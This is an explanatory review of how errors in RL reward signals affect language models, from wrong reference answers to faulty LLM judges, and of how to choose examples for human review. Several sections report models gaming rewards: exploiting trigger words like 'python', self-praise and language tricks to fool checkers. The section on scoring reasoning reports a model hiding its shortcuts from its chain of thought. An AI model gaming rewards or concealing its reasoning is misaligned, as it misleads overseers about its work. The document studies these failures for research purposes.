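Zhu and Kang doubted that the wrong answers used by Shao and colleagues were all wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced the answers while attempting problems from the DeepScaleR dataset, and an automatic checker had marked them wrong. Zhu and Kang read 20 of them and found 8 false negatives, correct answers that the checker had rejected. In some cases, the problem had several valid answers and the dataset stored only one. In others, the checker had failed to recognize the stored answer in a different format.

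They then cleaned the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, and a rule-based checker compared the supposedly wrong answer with the list. GPT-5 then looked for matches the rules had missed. People read 100 of its decisions, added the mistakes they found to its instructions, and repeated this with new samples of 100 until one contained no errors. The cleaning removed 16.4% of the examples and left 12,769.

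GPT-5 Pro may have listed some invalid answers, but that would only have removed a few wrong answers unnecessarily. Missed correct answers are the greater concern. If the true share were 16.4%, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct answers only about 1% of the time. The cleaning may therefore have left some correct answers in, and Zhu and Kang sensibly say that "at least" 16% were correct.

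Training on the cleaned wrong answers gave accuracy 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct ones. Accuracy was also lower by 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, two American mathematics competitions. Rewarding any answer in the requested format worked at least as well as training on the wrong answers, which suggests that the model learned little from them beyond the format.

The leaked answers probably explain some, but perhaps not all, of the difference between this result and Shao and colleagues' 5-point gap. Zhu and Kang kept many of the earlier training settings, but the two gaps come from separate experiments.

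Zhu and Kang also mixed wrong and correct answers in different proportions. The average score on five tests fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers and by 9.8 points with 100%. They conclude that no error rate is safe. A drop of 1.5 points is too small to establish this, since MATH-500 has only 500 problems and the two years of AIME have 60 between them. The steady decline at higher rates is harder to attribute to chance. When half the answers were wrong, five modified versions of GRPO, some designed to cope with wrong rewards, did not reliably recover the lost points.

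Replacing the reference answers with random whole numbers was much worse. The model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started, though random rewards had helped in Shao and colleagues' experiment. A random reward is as likely to go to a correct response as to an incorrect one, whereas a random reference answer almost never rewards a correct response. When only one response in a group of 16 matches the random number, its advantage is +3.9, so these rare matches may have had a large effect.

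### Why a model's own mistakes make harmful reference answers

Suppose the answer to a problem is 42, but the model outputs 45 in half of its attempts and 42 in a fifth of them. If someone stores 45 as the reference answer, half of the responses earn the reward. Each of these has an advantage of +1, while every other response, including the correct ones, has −1. Training then makes 45, already the model's most common answer, even more common.

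Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. In the example, the wrong reference answer earns the model 150% more reward than the correct one would. In training, they measured an average reward 149% higher with wrong reference answers than with correct ones, so a rising reward curve would have been misleading.

The model's responses also became less varied. Its entropy, a measure of how spread out its word choices are, was 9% lower on average than with correct answers. Its responses were 5.2 to 23.9% shorter, depending on the share of wrong answers. Zhu and Kang also let each model try a problem several times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. By this measure, the model trained on wrong answers scored up to 6.1 points lower than the model before training, so correct answers that it had once found occasionally had become rarer.

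If this explanation is right, a wrong reference answer should do less harm when the model never gives it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, compared the two cases. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and replaced some reference answers either with text that the model was unlikely to produce or with mistakes that it was currently making. Its average on six mathematics tests was 24.8 before training and changed as follows:

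| Share of wrong reference answers | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text the model was unlikely to produce | 44.5 | 38.7 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 36.2 |
| The model's own mistakes | 38.2 | 37.0 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 21.7 |

The difference is clearest when 90% of the reference answers are wrong, leaving only 80 correct. The model still gained 11.4 points when the 720 wrong answers were unreachable, because those problems mostly produced no update, but it ended below its starting point when they were its own mistakes.

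From 30% to 70%, the two kinds of wrong answer differ by less than two points, so the model's own mistakes seem to become much more harmful only when they heavily outnumber correct answers. The 6.3-point gap at 10% doesn't fit this pattern and may be a chance difference between runs.

Yang and colleagues also found a reason why a minority of wrong answers can do limited harm. When half of the reference answers were wrong, the model's most common answer at first became more accurate even on the wrongly labelled problems. They attribute this to learning from the correctly labelled problems, which improved the model's reasoning in general. Later in training, accuracy on the wrongly labelled problems fell behind accuracy on the correctly labelled ones.

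Their test may be harsher than training on real data, because they kept replacing the reference answer with the model's current mistake. In real data, a wrong reference answer stays fixed, and the model may stop giving that answer.

### Correcting 600 text-to-SQL examples

Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made. They used BIRD, a dataset for turning questions in ordinary language into database queries (text-to-SQL). The checker runs the model's query and the stored query and compares the results. If the question asks how many customers placed an order but the stored query counts orders, a model that correctly counts customers will usually receive no reward.

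They drew 600 random examples from BIRD's training set. One author proposed a correction for each faulty example, and a second author checked it. They repeated this until the correction passed, and another author settled any disagreement. They corrected 372 examples, or 62%, and recorded only two conflicts.

Next they trained five models, ranging from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original 600 examples and on the corrected 600. Each model could refine its query over several turns. It received a reward of 1 if the results matched, −1 if it left out the tags marking its final answer, and 0 otherwise. Training consisted of ten passes through the examples.

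BIRD's test questions also contain errors, so a model that had learned the original mistakes might have scored well by repeating them. Zhu and Kang therefore used a version of the 498-question test that the company Arcwise had corrected separately. Arcwise had changed 161 questions (32.3%), and two of the authors checked the changes and judged them valid.

All five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples. On 498 questions, that is about 28 to 60 more correct answers. A version of GRPO designed for noisy rewards did not consistently help. Models trained with it on the original examples scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on the corrected examples.

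This is the most direct evidence that correcting reference answers by hand is worthwhile, because the errors were real and the test set came from other people. It has several limits:

- The comparison is between 600 correct examples and a mixture of 228 correct and 372 faulty ones. It can't separate harm done by the faulty examples from the benefit of having more correct ones. Training on the 228 alone would help to distinguish these, and would show whether deleting faulty examples works as well as correcting them.
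- The second author was checking a proposed correction, not writing a query from scratch. The small number of conflicts may partly reflect how easy it is to accept a plausible proposal.
- An error rate of 62% is extreme. The experiment doesn't show what correcting a dataset with 5% errors would gain.
- The five models shared the same training examples and test questions, so they are not five independent confirmations.

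Zhu and Kang note that they studied only tasks with definite answers and rewards for the final result. *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), a summary by the study's sponsor, Bridgewater AIA Labs, announces the release of the cleaned mathematics dataset, trained models and training scripts, which should make the mathematics results easier to check.

### Why the experiments disagree

Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the disagreement to the kind of error. Lv et al. and Plesner et al. flipped rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that the model already tended to give. Random flips at a rate below one half leave J positive on average for every question, but a wrong reference answer that the model can produce makes J negative every time that question comes up.

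Repetition adds to this difference. The BIRD models were trained on every example ten times. Lv and colleagues' results cover 150 steps with a batch size of 128, or about 19,000 questions from a set of 57,000. Hardly any question would have come up twice, so there was little chance to reinforce the same wrong answer.

The harm from an error also depends on whether it affects a whole group of responses or only one. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping single responses did more harm than flipping whole groups. At a 10% flip rate, Qwen3-8B's best score was 0.864 with single-response flips and 0.891 with whole-group flips, compared with 0.900 without flips. The single-response result comes from only two runs, but a second model showed the same pattern. Lv and colleagues, by contrast, dismiss single-response flips as nearly harmless because they expect them only to slow learning.

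When every response in a group is correct, a checker that marks them all wrong causes no update, but a checker that marks only one wrong gives that response a large penalty. Real checkers probably fall between these cases, since their mistakes on responses to the same question are correlated.

The effect of wrong rewards also depends on the model. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B tolerated flipped rewards poorly. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed at a 30% flip rate, even though J is 0.4 at that rate, which predicts only slower learning. Llama and OLMo 2 models also gained little or got worse with the random rewards that had helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

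Researchers still disagree about why Qwen gained. Shao and colleagues think that clipping, the limit GRPO places on each update, strengthened the model's existing habit of reasoning in code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests instead that the model had already seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new test that Qwen couldn't have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. MATH-500 is therefore a poor test of that model's tolerance for noise. This problem also affects Zhu and Kang's MATH-500 result, but not their results on AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, because those tests came out after the model was released.

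Under some training settings, errors that would otherwise only delay learning can cause a lasting loss in performance. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and no clipping. Restoring clipping recovered about six points in a short test.

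The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

### Whether false positives cost more than false negatives

Gupta and Joshi conclude that false positives are more harmful than false negatives at equal J. They base this on two results at J = 0.3 in Rad and colleagues' experiment, where the model solved 16.0% of problems with only false negatives and 14.6% with only false positives. The difference is about eight problems out of 594, averaged over five runs.

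The advantage formula suggests that the ranking depends on how often the model succeeds, and that false positives should do more harm on hard questions and false negatives on easy ones. Suppose the model gets a question right 13% of the time, about the average at the start of that experiment, and writes eight responses. With a 70% false-negative rate, the average advantage of a correct response is 0.75 higher than that of an incorrect one. With a 70% false-positive rate, the difference is only 0.60, because most of the rewards go to wrong responses. For a question that the model gets right 87% of the time, the two figures swap.

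Rad and colleagues' equation for late training is consistent with this, since it predicts that the last errors disappear faster when there are no false negatives. They cite the equation as support for their finding that false negatives are easier to tolerate, but it suggests the opposite.

Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but their experiment can't show which kind of error does more harm. Each error applied to all the correct or all the incorrect responses in a group at once, so swapping the two rates leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged. Their test of language models as checkers is suggestive but also inconclusive. Qwen3-8B reached a best score of 0.871 when trained with a 30-billion-parameter checker, but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Both checkers accepted more than 90% of correct programs, and the smaller one's approvals were less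 often right. But each result comes from a single run, and the share of approvals that are right also falls when the model being trained writes worse programs.

Naturally occurring errors don't follow a simple ranking either. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which fixing a mathematics checker's false negatives raised the average score from 51.82 to 54.46. In another, false positives from incomplete MBPP tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. The model had not learned to exploit the missing tests, and false positives are far more dangerous when a model learns to trigger them.

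## Systematic errors that a model learns to repeat

A model can learn to trigger a false positive when the same feature causes the scorer to make that error on many different prompts. Each wrong reward makes the model more likely to produce the feature, so more responses contain it and receive wrong rewards. The error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of the rate a few hundred steps later.

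Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and 1% of its responses contain the phrase "I have double-checked this", which has no bearing on whether the answer is right. One LLM judge accepts every response with the phrase and scores all others correctly. Since 60% of the responses with the phrase are wrong, this judge wrongly accepts 0.6% of all responses. A second judge ignores the phrase but accepts a random 20% of wrong answers, so it wrongly accepts 12% of all responses.

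After each round, developers fine-tune the model on the accepted responses, so the phrase becomes as common in the next round as it was among those responses. Assume that accuracy stays at 40%, because every question needs its own answer while the phrase works on all of them. The first judge accepts all responses with the phrase and 40% of the rest, which multiplies the odds of the phrase by 2.5 each round:

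| Round | Responses with the phrase | Wrongly accepted by the first judge | Wrongly accepted by the second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.6% | 12% |
| 3 | 6% | 4% | 12% |
| 5 | 28% | 17% | 12% |
| 7 | 71% | 43% | 12% |
| 9 | 94% | 56% | 12% |

By round 9, the first judge accepts nearly everything, so its scores barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The second judge still favors right answers as strongly as it did at the start. If responses with the phrase were always wrong, the first judge would also reduce accuracy from 39.6% to 2.4%.

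The phrase spreads more slowly when the model is already good at the task. At 80% accuracy, the odds of the phrase appearing would grow only 1.25-fold per round, and it would appear in about 6% of responses by round 9. Such errors are therefore most dangerous on hard tasks, where the model earns few rewards for correct answers.

### Trigger words in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Software can check these perfectly, so the researchers could add one fault at a time to the checker and still measure true accuracy. They trained two models for 500 steps and tested them on 500 new sums:

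| Checker during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

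Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points, while accepting any response that contained "python" lowered it by 85 points, to far below its level before training.

The trigger word "python" did more damage than "Certainly" because with it the models wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output. When they used "Certainly", they put it at the start and then mostly worked through the sum properly.

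Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from a perfect checker. It is positive if those responses tend to be better than the model's other responses. They then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word triggers, one per run. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger | Responses containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
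|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

When triggers accompanied good work, the model produced them in nearly every response, was rewarded whether or not the sum was right, and stopped improving. Triggers that accompanied bad work either ruined the model or did no harm, depending on how common they were at the start. "Reason step by" came from the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was less than half as common at the start and disappeared as correct answers became more common.

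A trigger can't do damage if the model never produces it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, never wrote "python" during these runs, and it learned as if the checker were perfect. A faulty checker that is disastrous for one model can therefore be harmless for another.

How often the trigger earns the false reward also matters. When "python" earned it only 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps. When the trigger worked only half the time, neither model exploited it, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity assumes perfect scoring and doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. A simpler explanation is that once a model learns to get most sums right, it gets more reward from solving them than from a trigger that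 works half the time.

The initial error rate was a poor predictor of the damage. In one test, the checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or answers that were slightly too low, but not both. This range was half as wide as when it accepted both, so fewer wrong answers passed at first, yet the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The one-sided errors probably taught them to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

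In another test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first included nearly all correct answers. This only delayed learning, because both models learned to produce answers that the checker accepted. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

For the milder faults, using a perfect checker on one step in ten let the models eventually get past their plateaus, although they usually kept writing the trigger alongside correct work. Preventing the "python" collapse required a perfect checker on every second step.

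These results held across repeated runs and on a 32-billion-parameter model. But the task was narrow, and Egashira and colleagues chose the errors themselves.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Errors that occur naturally can be much less damaging. In the experiment with incomplete MBPP tests mentioned earlier, from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, with five runs of each. Rewards for one version came from the original tests, about three per problem. Rewards for the other came from a different set of tests, about 105 per problem.

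The version trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward but scored only 0.20 points lower on 292 held-out problems, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 higher. False positives made up 14.5% of its rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, so the model didn't learn to produce them more often. Continuing training to 800 steps made no difference.

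The most likely reason is that no single trick worked on every problem. The tests for one problem might omit negative numbers, and those for another might omit empty lists. "Python" earned a reward on every sum, but a program that exploits one gap in MBPP's tests does not help on other problems. Even on the problem where wrong programs kept appearing longest, all 55 confirmed examples were different. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes.

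GRPO also does little to make a model favor these programs over correct ones, because a correct and an incorrect program in the same group get the same advantage if both pass. When every passing program in a group is wrong, training favors only wrong code. This happened in about 12% of the groups where any program passed.

The result is less reassuring than it looks. Training improved both versions by less than three points on held-out MBPP problems and less than two on another test, so there was little improvement for the leaks to reduce. The stricter tests were faulty too. Zhang first classed 69% of the false positives as really wrong, but only 48% after revising the rules for spotting faulty tests three times. On held-out problems whose own tests were leaky, the model trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse, but five problems accounted for most of that gap, and it did not clearly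 appear in two other models.

Zhang also found a way to predict, with little compute, which problems would produce wrong rewards. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each problem and ran them through both sets of tests. Ranking the problems by how many wrong programs passed gave a similar order to ranking them by false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On problems this check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

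### LLM judges with a favorite feature

A model can exploit an LLM judge more easily than a set of tests, because one phrase may earn a high score on any prompt. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:", an opening that the judge tended to accept as a correct answer. With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

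Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such weaknesses to see when a model would learn to exploit them. They trained Qwen3-4B with an LLM judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself, and a set format. They tested each on two datasets, one about following instructions and one about health, and used the score without the bonus to measure real quality.

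The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight cases, starting between steps 68 and 478. In five of those six, use of the feature then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model missed the other two because the features were so rare in that kind of text.

The model more quickly exploited features that its good responses already tended to have. Ordinary training made those features more common, which gave the bonus more chances to take effect. On the instruction dataset, self-praise was more common in bad responses, and the model took the longest to exploit it, so a developer who stopped checking after 400 steps would have thought that run was healthy.

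A second judge could also miss the damage. On an instruction-following test, the self-praising model scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without any bonus. But on Arena-Hard, a general test that another language model grades, the self-praising model scored slightly higher, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the grader favors some of the same features.

### OpenAI's goblins

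OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in detail a similar error in ChatGPT. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming, and no test score had dropped.

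The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and staff and users noticed. This time OpenAI broke the mentions down by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality used a hidden instruction telling the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other responses.

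The instruction explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, scoring the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

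That still didn't explain why goblins appeared when nobody had chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instruction, even though the reward applied only with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from cases with the instruction to cases without it. The evidence is suggestive, but a training run without the Nerdy reward would have been a stronger test, and OpenAI doesn't report one.

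The habit could also spread when later models were trained to imitate outputs from reinforcement learning. OpenAI searched the imitation data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Removing the reward did not undo its effects on the data it had already shaped or on GPT-5.5, which had already started training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees testing it in Codex noticed at once, and OpenAI added an instruction to curb the habit.

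Reused data can pass on harmful habits in the same way as harmless ones like the goblins. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models imitated examples, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed.

The goblin case is difficult for human review because few of the individual scores were clearly wrong. The instruction was to use playful language, so a reviewer who read one goblin metaphor could reasonably have given it a high score. The error was a small, consistent preference that showed up only when staff compared many outputs with and without the words.

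### Correct scores applied to the wrong text

A scorer that judges correctly can also train the wrong behavior if it reads text it was not meant to score. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often try not to reward or penalize this reasoning, because it can reveal whether a model is cheating. If a scorer penalizes shortcuts and can see the reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them in its reasoning.

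Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the scorer could see the model's reasoning. Over the run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

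As a rough estimate from these figures, the model mentioned about 89 of every 100 shortcuts at the start and hid 11. By the end, those 100 had grown to about 126, of which it mentioned 80 and hid 46. A reviewer who relied on the reasoning would have seen a slight fall in shortcuts, when the total had risen by about a quarter. In a comparable run where the scorer had no access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to hide more of its shortcuts.

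Models' written reasoning (chain of thought, or "CoT") was also exposed to scoring at Anthropic, on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses the company's report that a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to scoring in about 8% of training episodes. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It occurred only in three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and technical problems. A separate, earlier error had exposed reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

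It isn't clear how much this changed the models. Redwood Research, a safety research group, thinks that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but guesses that the accidents were not the main reason.

Redwood argues that reading 100 random examples of the exact text sent to the scorer would probably have caught the larger error. The error rate supports this, since at 8%, the chance that 100 random examples contain no exposed reasoning is about 1 in 4,000. A sample of that size would have had at most a 1% chance of including an example of the smaller error.

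To catch this fault, reviewers would have to see what the scorer saw and know that it should not include the reasoning. Reviewers shown only the prompt, the answer and the score could not have found the fault, because every score might look right. Redwood also suggests testing automatically whether the score changes when only the reasoning is changed.

### Looking for what the errors share

Reviewers can miss a learnable error if they look only at the overall error rate. Suppose they check 200 responses and find 12 that scored too high, an error rate of 6%. If 20 of the 200 responses end with a compliment to the user, and compliments are unrelated to the errors, about one of the 12 should end with a compliment. If seven do, the error rate is 35% among responses with a compliment and 3% among the rest, and training on these scores is likely to teach the model to flatter users.

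To find such a pattern, a reviewer also has to look at the correctly scored responses. Compliments in seven of the 12 wrongly scored responses would mean little if most of the correctly scored ones also contained a compliment. With only 12 errors, a reviewer who tries enough features will also find one that matches by chance, so checking the suspected feature on a fresh sample helps. Comparing outputs for the same task, as OpenAI did, is better still because it holds the difficulty of the prompt constant.

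A feature that is rare before training may not appear in the sample, so the check needs repeating on the model's later outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe a medical training run in which a weak LLM judge marked responses against a list of criteria. Among the criteria that the judge newly counted as met, the share that the responses did not actually meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such rise with a stronger judge.

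## Choosing which examples people should read

Reviewers need to compare many errors to see what they have in common, but reading takes time. Suppose a dataset has 60,000 preference pairs, 9,000 of them (15%) are mislabeled, and the reviewers can read 3,000 pairs. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 450 errors. If a program flags suspicious pairs and half of the pairs it flags are mislabeled, 3,000 flagged pairs would contain 1,500 errors.

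Correcting either set would leave most of the 9,000 errors. Correcting the randomly chosen pairs would lower the error rate to 14.3%, and correcting the flagged pairs would lower it to 12.5%. Even if every flag were right, 6,000 errors would remain.

Reading examples does much more good when it reveals a pattern of errors that someone can correct in bulk. Suppose 10,000 of the pairs are about programming, and the LLM judge that labelled them always chose the program with more comments, which was the worse one 60% of the time. Those pairs would contain 6,000 of the 9,000 errors. A random 300 pairs would include about 50 programming pairs, 30 of them mislabelled, and 250 other pairs, 15 of them mislabelled. The reviewers would see where the problem was after using a tenth of their budget, and having a better judge rescore the programming pairs could remove most of the 6,000 errors.

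The choice of pairs therefore matters for the kinds of error it exposes as well as for the number.

### What each choice finds and misses

| Pairs to read | Errors this finds | Errors this misses |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | All kinds, in proportion to how common they are | Rare faults |
| The highest and lowest scores | Software faults that produce extreme scores, and features that a judge greatly overrates | Errors in the middle of the scale |
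| Scores that contradict their written explanation | Parsing errors, joining errors and corrupted scores | Errors of judgement, where the explanation is wrong too |
| Labels that a reward model contradicts | Slips and swaps on clear pairs | Errors that the reward model has learned, and errors on close pairs |
| Pairs on which several judges disagree | Ambiguous prompts and gaps in the rubric | Errors that the judges share |

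Reading the highest-scoring examples exposed UltraFeedback's false 10s because the errors happened to be there. This is a sensible first check for any dataset that developers filter by score, since the model will learn to imitate the top-scoring examples. Checking scores against their explanations works only if the dataset stores explanations, but much of the work can be automated. An LLM can read each explanation with the number removed, guess the score, and flag guesses that differ greatly from the recorded score.

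Disagreement between judges helps reviewers find errors only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three LLM judges each choose the wrong response in 20% of pairs, independently. They will split on 48% of the pairs, and the majority will be wrong in 20% of those. When all three agree, they will be wrong only 1.5% of the time, so reviewers will find far more errors by reading the splits. Now suppose the judges also share a preference for long responses, which makes all three wrong on another 10% of the pairs. Unanimous verdicts are then wrong 19% of the time, and reviewers who read the splits will find hardly more errors than if they read pairs at random.

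Judges also disagree on pairs that have no clear winner, and reading these can use up the budget without correcting any errors. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they couldn't decide.

Reviewers can combine random and targeted reading. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a model estimates the chance that each machine-written label is wrong, and people review a sample in which likelier errors have a higher chance of selection. If the program records those chances, reviewers can also use the same sample to estimate the overall error rate. An error in a pair with a 50% chance of selection counts as two errors, and one in a pair with a 2% chance counts as 50. This works only if every pair has some chance of selection, and the estimate will be unstable if it depends on a few errors that count as 50 each.

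### How accurate automatic flags are

Flagging labels that conflict with the rewards from a reward model or DPO model takes very little extra computation, because training already computes the reward gap for every pair. Researchers can test this method by deliberately flipping some labels and checking how many it flags.

Cho and colleagues built a version of DPO that gives each pair separate weights for the label being correct, flipped or a tie. When they flipped 20% of the labels, the average weight on "flipped" was 0.473 for those pairs and 0.197 for the others. The AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a higher weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one, was 0.731. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1.

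Even an AUROC as low as 0.731 can be enough when people can read only a small share of the pairs. If the weights in both groups followed normal distributions with equal spread, the 3,000 most suspicious of the 60,000 pairs would contain about 1,430 errors, close to the 1,500 in the example. Errors would make up a smaller share of the pairs further down the ranking.

Luo and colleagues got weaker results with their own method. After two passes through their UltraFeedback pairs, it flagged 30 to 31% of the flipped pairs and 11 to 13% of the unflipped ones. Its precision, the share of flags that were right, was between 24% and 50% at flip rates of 10 to 30%. Precision depends heavily on the error rate. At an error rate of 15%, the same detection rates would give a precision of about 31%, so 3,000 flagged pairs would contain about 930 errors.

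The flags were much more accurate in simulations. When Luo and colleagues flipped only clear-cut simulated pairs, their method caught 95% of the flips, and 91% of the pairs it flagged had been flipped. They suggest that a language model's reward gaps distinguish flipped pairs less clearly than the simulated gaps did.

They also applied Cho and colleagues' method to their own data with 20% of the labels flipped. Flipped pairs received 20% of the total correction, no better than chance, possibly because the model was small and had few pairs to learn from. The accuracy of flags on one model and dataset is evidently a poor guide to their accuracy on another.

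In both experiments, some apparent false alarms may have been real errors already in UltraFeedback, so true precision could be somewhat higher than these figures suggest. Cho and colleagues' weights also predicted which original labels conflicted with a separate reward model's scores, with an AUROC of 0.779. But flags may catch a smaller share of annotators' own mistakes than of planted errors, because annotators' mistakes are probably concentrated in pairs of similar quality.

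*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) flags labels that conflict with a separately computed score. For each UltraFeedback response, this score measures similarity to an answer from GPT-4o. One flagged prompt asks who sings "Jim Dandy to the Rescue" in the film *Overboard*. UltraFeedback gave 3.25 to a response that answered "Cher" and then moved on to another question, but 2.75 to the correct answer, "LaVern Baker".

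The example is convincing, but the formula behind the flags is a poor measure of disagreement. Lee and colleagues use cosine similarity, which treats each list of scores as an arrow and measures the angle between them. When all the scores are positive, the result depends more on how unequal they are than on their order. The four responses to the *Overboard* question give a similarity of 0.67. Swapping the two UltraFeedback scores so that the right answer came first would raise it only to 0.73. If the similarity ratings had instead been 0.70, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.95, the reverse of UltraFeedback's order, the result would have been 0.98 and the prompt would have looked fine, even though a rank correlation, which compares only the order, would have been −1.

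Lee and colleagues tested the flags by training models, not by having people read the flagged responses. Models trained on the 1% of prompts with the lowest agreement did worse on most measures than models trained on the 1% with the highest. Replacing the low-agreement group's labels with preferences from the new ratings improved some results and worsened others, so it is still unclear how many of the flags were right.

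### RLTHF

RLTHF (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback) goes beyond flagging. It uses a small number of human labels to correct many pairs that nobody reads. Xu and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, describe the following steps:

1. An LLM labels every pair, guided by a description of the task and a list of criteria.
2. A reward model trains on those labels.
3. A program ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward gap supports the label, and looks for two sharp bends in the resulting curve. Labels above the first bend are probably right, and those below the second are doubtful.
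4. At the very bottom, where the reward model contradicts the label most strongly, the program reverses the labels without anyone reading them. People start labelling just above that point.
5. The next training set combines the human labels, each repeated four times, with the LLM labels that the reward model supports most. It leaves out many of the labels in between.
6. A new reward model trains on this set, and the cycle repeats. The last reward model then relabels the whole dataset.

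Xu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 pairs of chatbot replies, and TL;DR, which has 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They ran the cycle on a random quarter of each dataset, and each round used human labels for 4% of that quarter. On HH-RLHF, accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% after human labels were used for 6% of the full dataset. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the full dataset.

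If the training pairs resemble the test pairs, GPT-4o mislabelled about 41,000 pairs in HH-RLHF and the final reward model mislabelled about 17,000. Roughly 9,700 human labels would then have removed 24,000 errors, or 2.5 per label, whereas correcting only the pairs people read can remove at most one per label.

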